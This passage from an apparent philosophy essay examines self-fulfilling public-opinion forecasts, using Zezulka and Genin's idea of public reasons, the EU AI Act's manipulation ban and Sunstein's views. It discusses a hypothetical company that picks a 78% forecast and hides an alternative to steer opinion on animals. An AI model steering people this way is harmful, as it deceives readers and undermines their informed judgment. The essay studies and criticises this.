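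Cohen also criticises her remedy, which he sums up as living well and opting out of society. For self-fulfilling forecasts, the remedy is better than it sounds, because the high forecast won't come true once enough people ignore the AI, however determined the company is. People who refuse to let a forecast settle their moral views protect others as well as themselves. A low forecast could still come true, though.

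### What public forecasts owe to deliberation

Zezulka and Genin reject the idea that a forecaster should aim for self-fulfilling forecasts. In one of their examples, an algorithm predicts that pneumonia patients with asthma have a low risk of dying, which was true in the past because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors now rely on the prediction and send these patients home, many will do badly. A forecaster who wanted only to be right could predict a moderate risk instead. The patients would then get a moderate level of care and die at about the predicted rate, so the forecast would be accurate even though they would be worse off than they needed to be.

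Zezulka and Genin are just as critical of forecasters who steer people towards good outcomes, and illustrate the problem with an invented story about Austrian employment offices. Analysts who want to help unemployed women know that caseworkers in Graz reserve training places for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment, so they label more women there as moderate risk. This works until the caseworkers notice the shift in the figures. They then stop trusting the labels and start giving places to people marked as low risk, who are more often men. Zezulka and Genin draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that a speaker can pursue such hidden aims only as long as the listener doesn't find out.

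The same thing could happen to the company. If the public discovered that the company had chosen the 78% forecast to promote a cause, people might distrust its other forecasts too, including an honest one that a bank is sound. The damage would be worse if people also stopped trusting other forecasters who had never steered anyone.

Zezulka and Genin instead want a prediction to let people evaluate their options in light of both their own values and other people's. Predictions that meet both standards can serve as what political philosophers call public reasons, which people who disagree about values can all accept as a plausible basis for a decision. A forecast chosen to help one side can't do this. The farmer and the animal rights campaigner can't use the 78% figure to settle anything between them, because it already reflects the company's own answer.

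For the employment office, they recommend predicting how each worker would do with and without training. Caseworkers who favour the neediest and those who favour efficiency can then argue from the same estimates. In an earlier study using Swiss data, Zezulka and Genin found that training the workers at highest risk narrowed the gap between women's and men's job prospects without raising long-term unemployment overall, so the two priorities conflicted less than the caseworkers thought.

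This solution doesn't carry over completely to forecasts of public opinion. Zezulka and Genin assume that reporting the estimates won't change them, which is reasonable when a caseworker reads about somebody else. But when the public reads forecasts of its own opinions, reading them can change those opinions, so publishing every self-fulfilling forecast can produce an outcome that none of them predicted.

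A forecaster could still tell people what their future opinions are likely to depend on, apart from the forecast itself. It might estimate how endorsement would differ if lab-grown meat became cheap, or if new research showed that fish feel more pain than people had assumed. Those estimates would also influence people, but they would give both sides something to discuss, and a reader could accept them without first accepting the company's view of animals.

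### What European law prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to a person or group. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

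The company's 78% forecast might meet the first of these conditions, since the company deliberately hid the alternative and left readers less well informed. The others are harder to meet. Changing one's mind about animals isn't obviously a decision in the Act's sense, although giving up meat or voting for a ban on livestock farming would be. A forecast left over from training would probably not be covered at all, because nobody used a purposefully manipulative technique.

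The harm condition also applies differently to the two forecasts. Farmers who lost their livelihoods after a forecast of 78% could at least argue that they had suffered significant harm. After a forecast of 22%, the main victims, if any, would be animals, and the ban only covers harm to people. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to publish 22%, without considering what the public was asking about.

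Lawmakers could lower these thresholds, but Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) suggests that they should be careful. He defends a moral right not to be manipulated but warns that a legal right could easily be too vague and too broad. He would start by prohibiting the worst practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in schemes that take people's money. He also thinks it is hard to object to a nudge that has a legitimate aim and is fully transparent and open to public scrutiny. Requiring large forecasters to disclose when they know of other forecasts that would also come true would fit that approach better than a wider ban.

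Even under the present law, a regulator would have to show that people decided differently because of a forecast that turned out to be right. The best evidence would be the company's own estimate of what would have happened if it had published 22%, which the regulator could not obtain if the company never made one.
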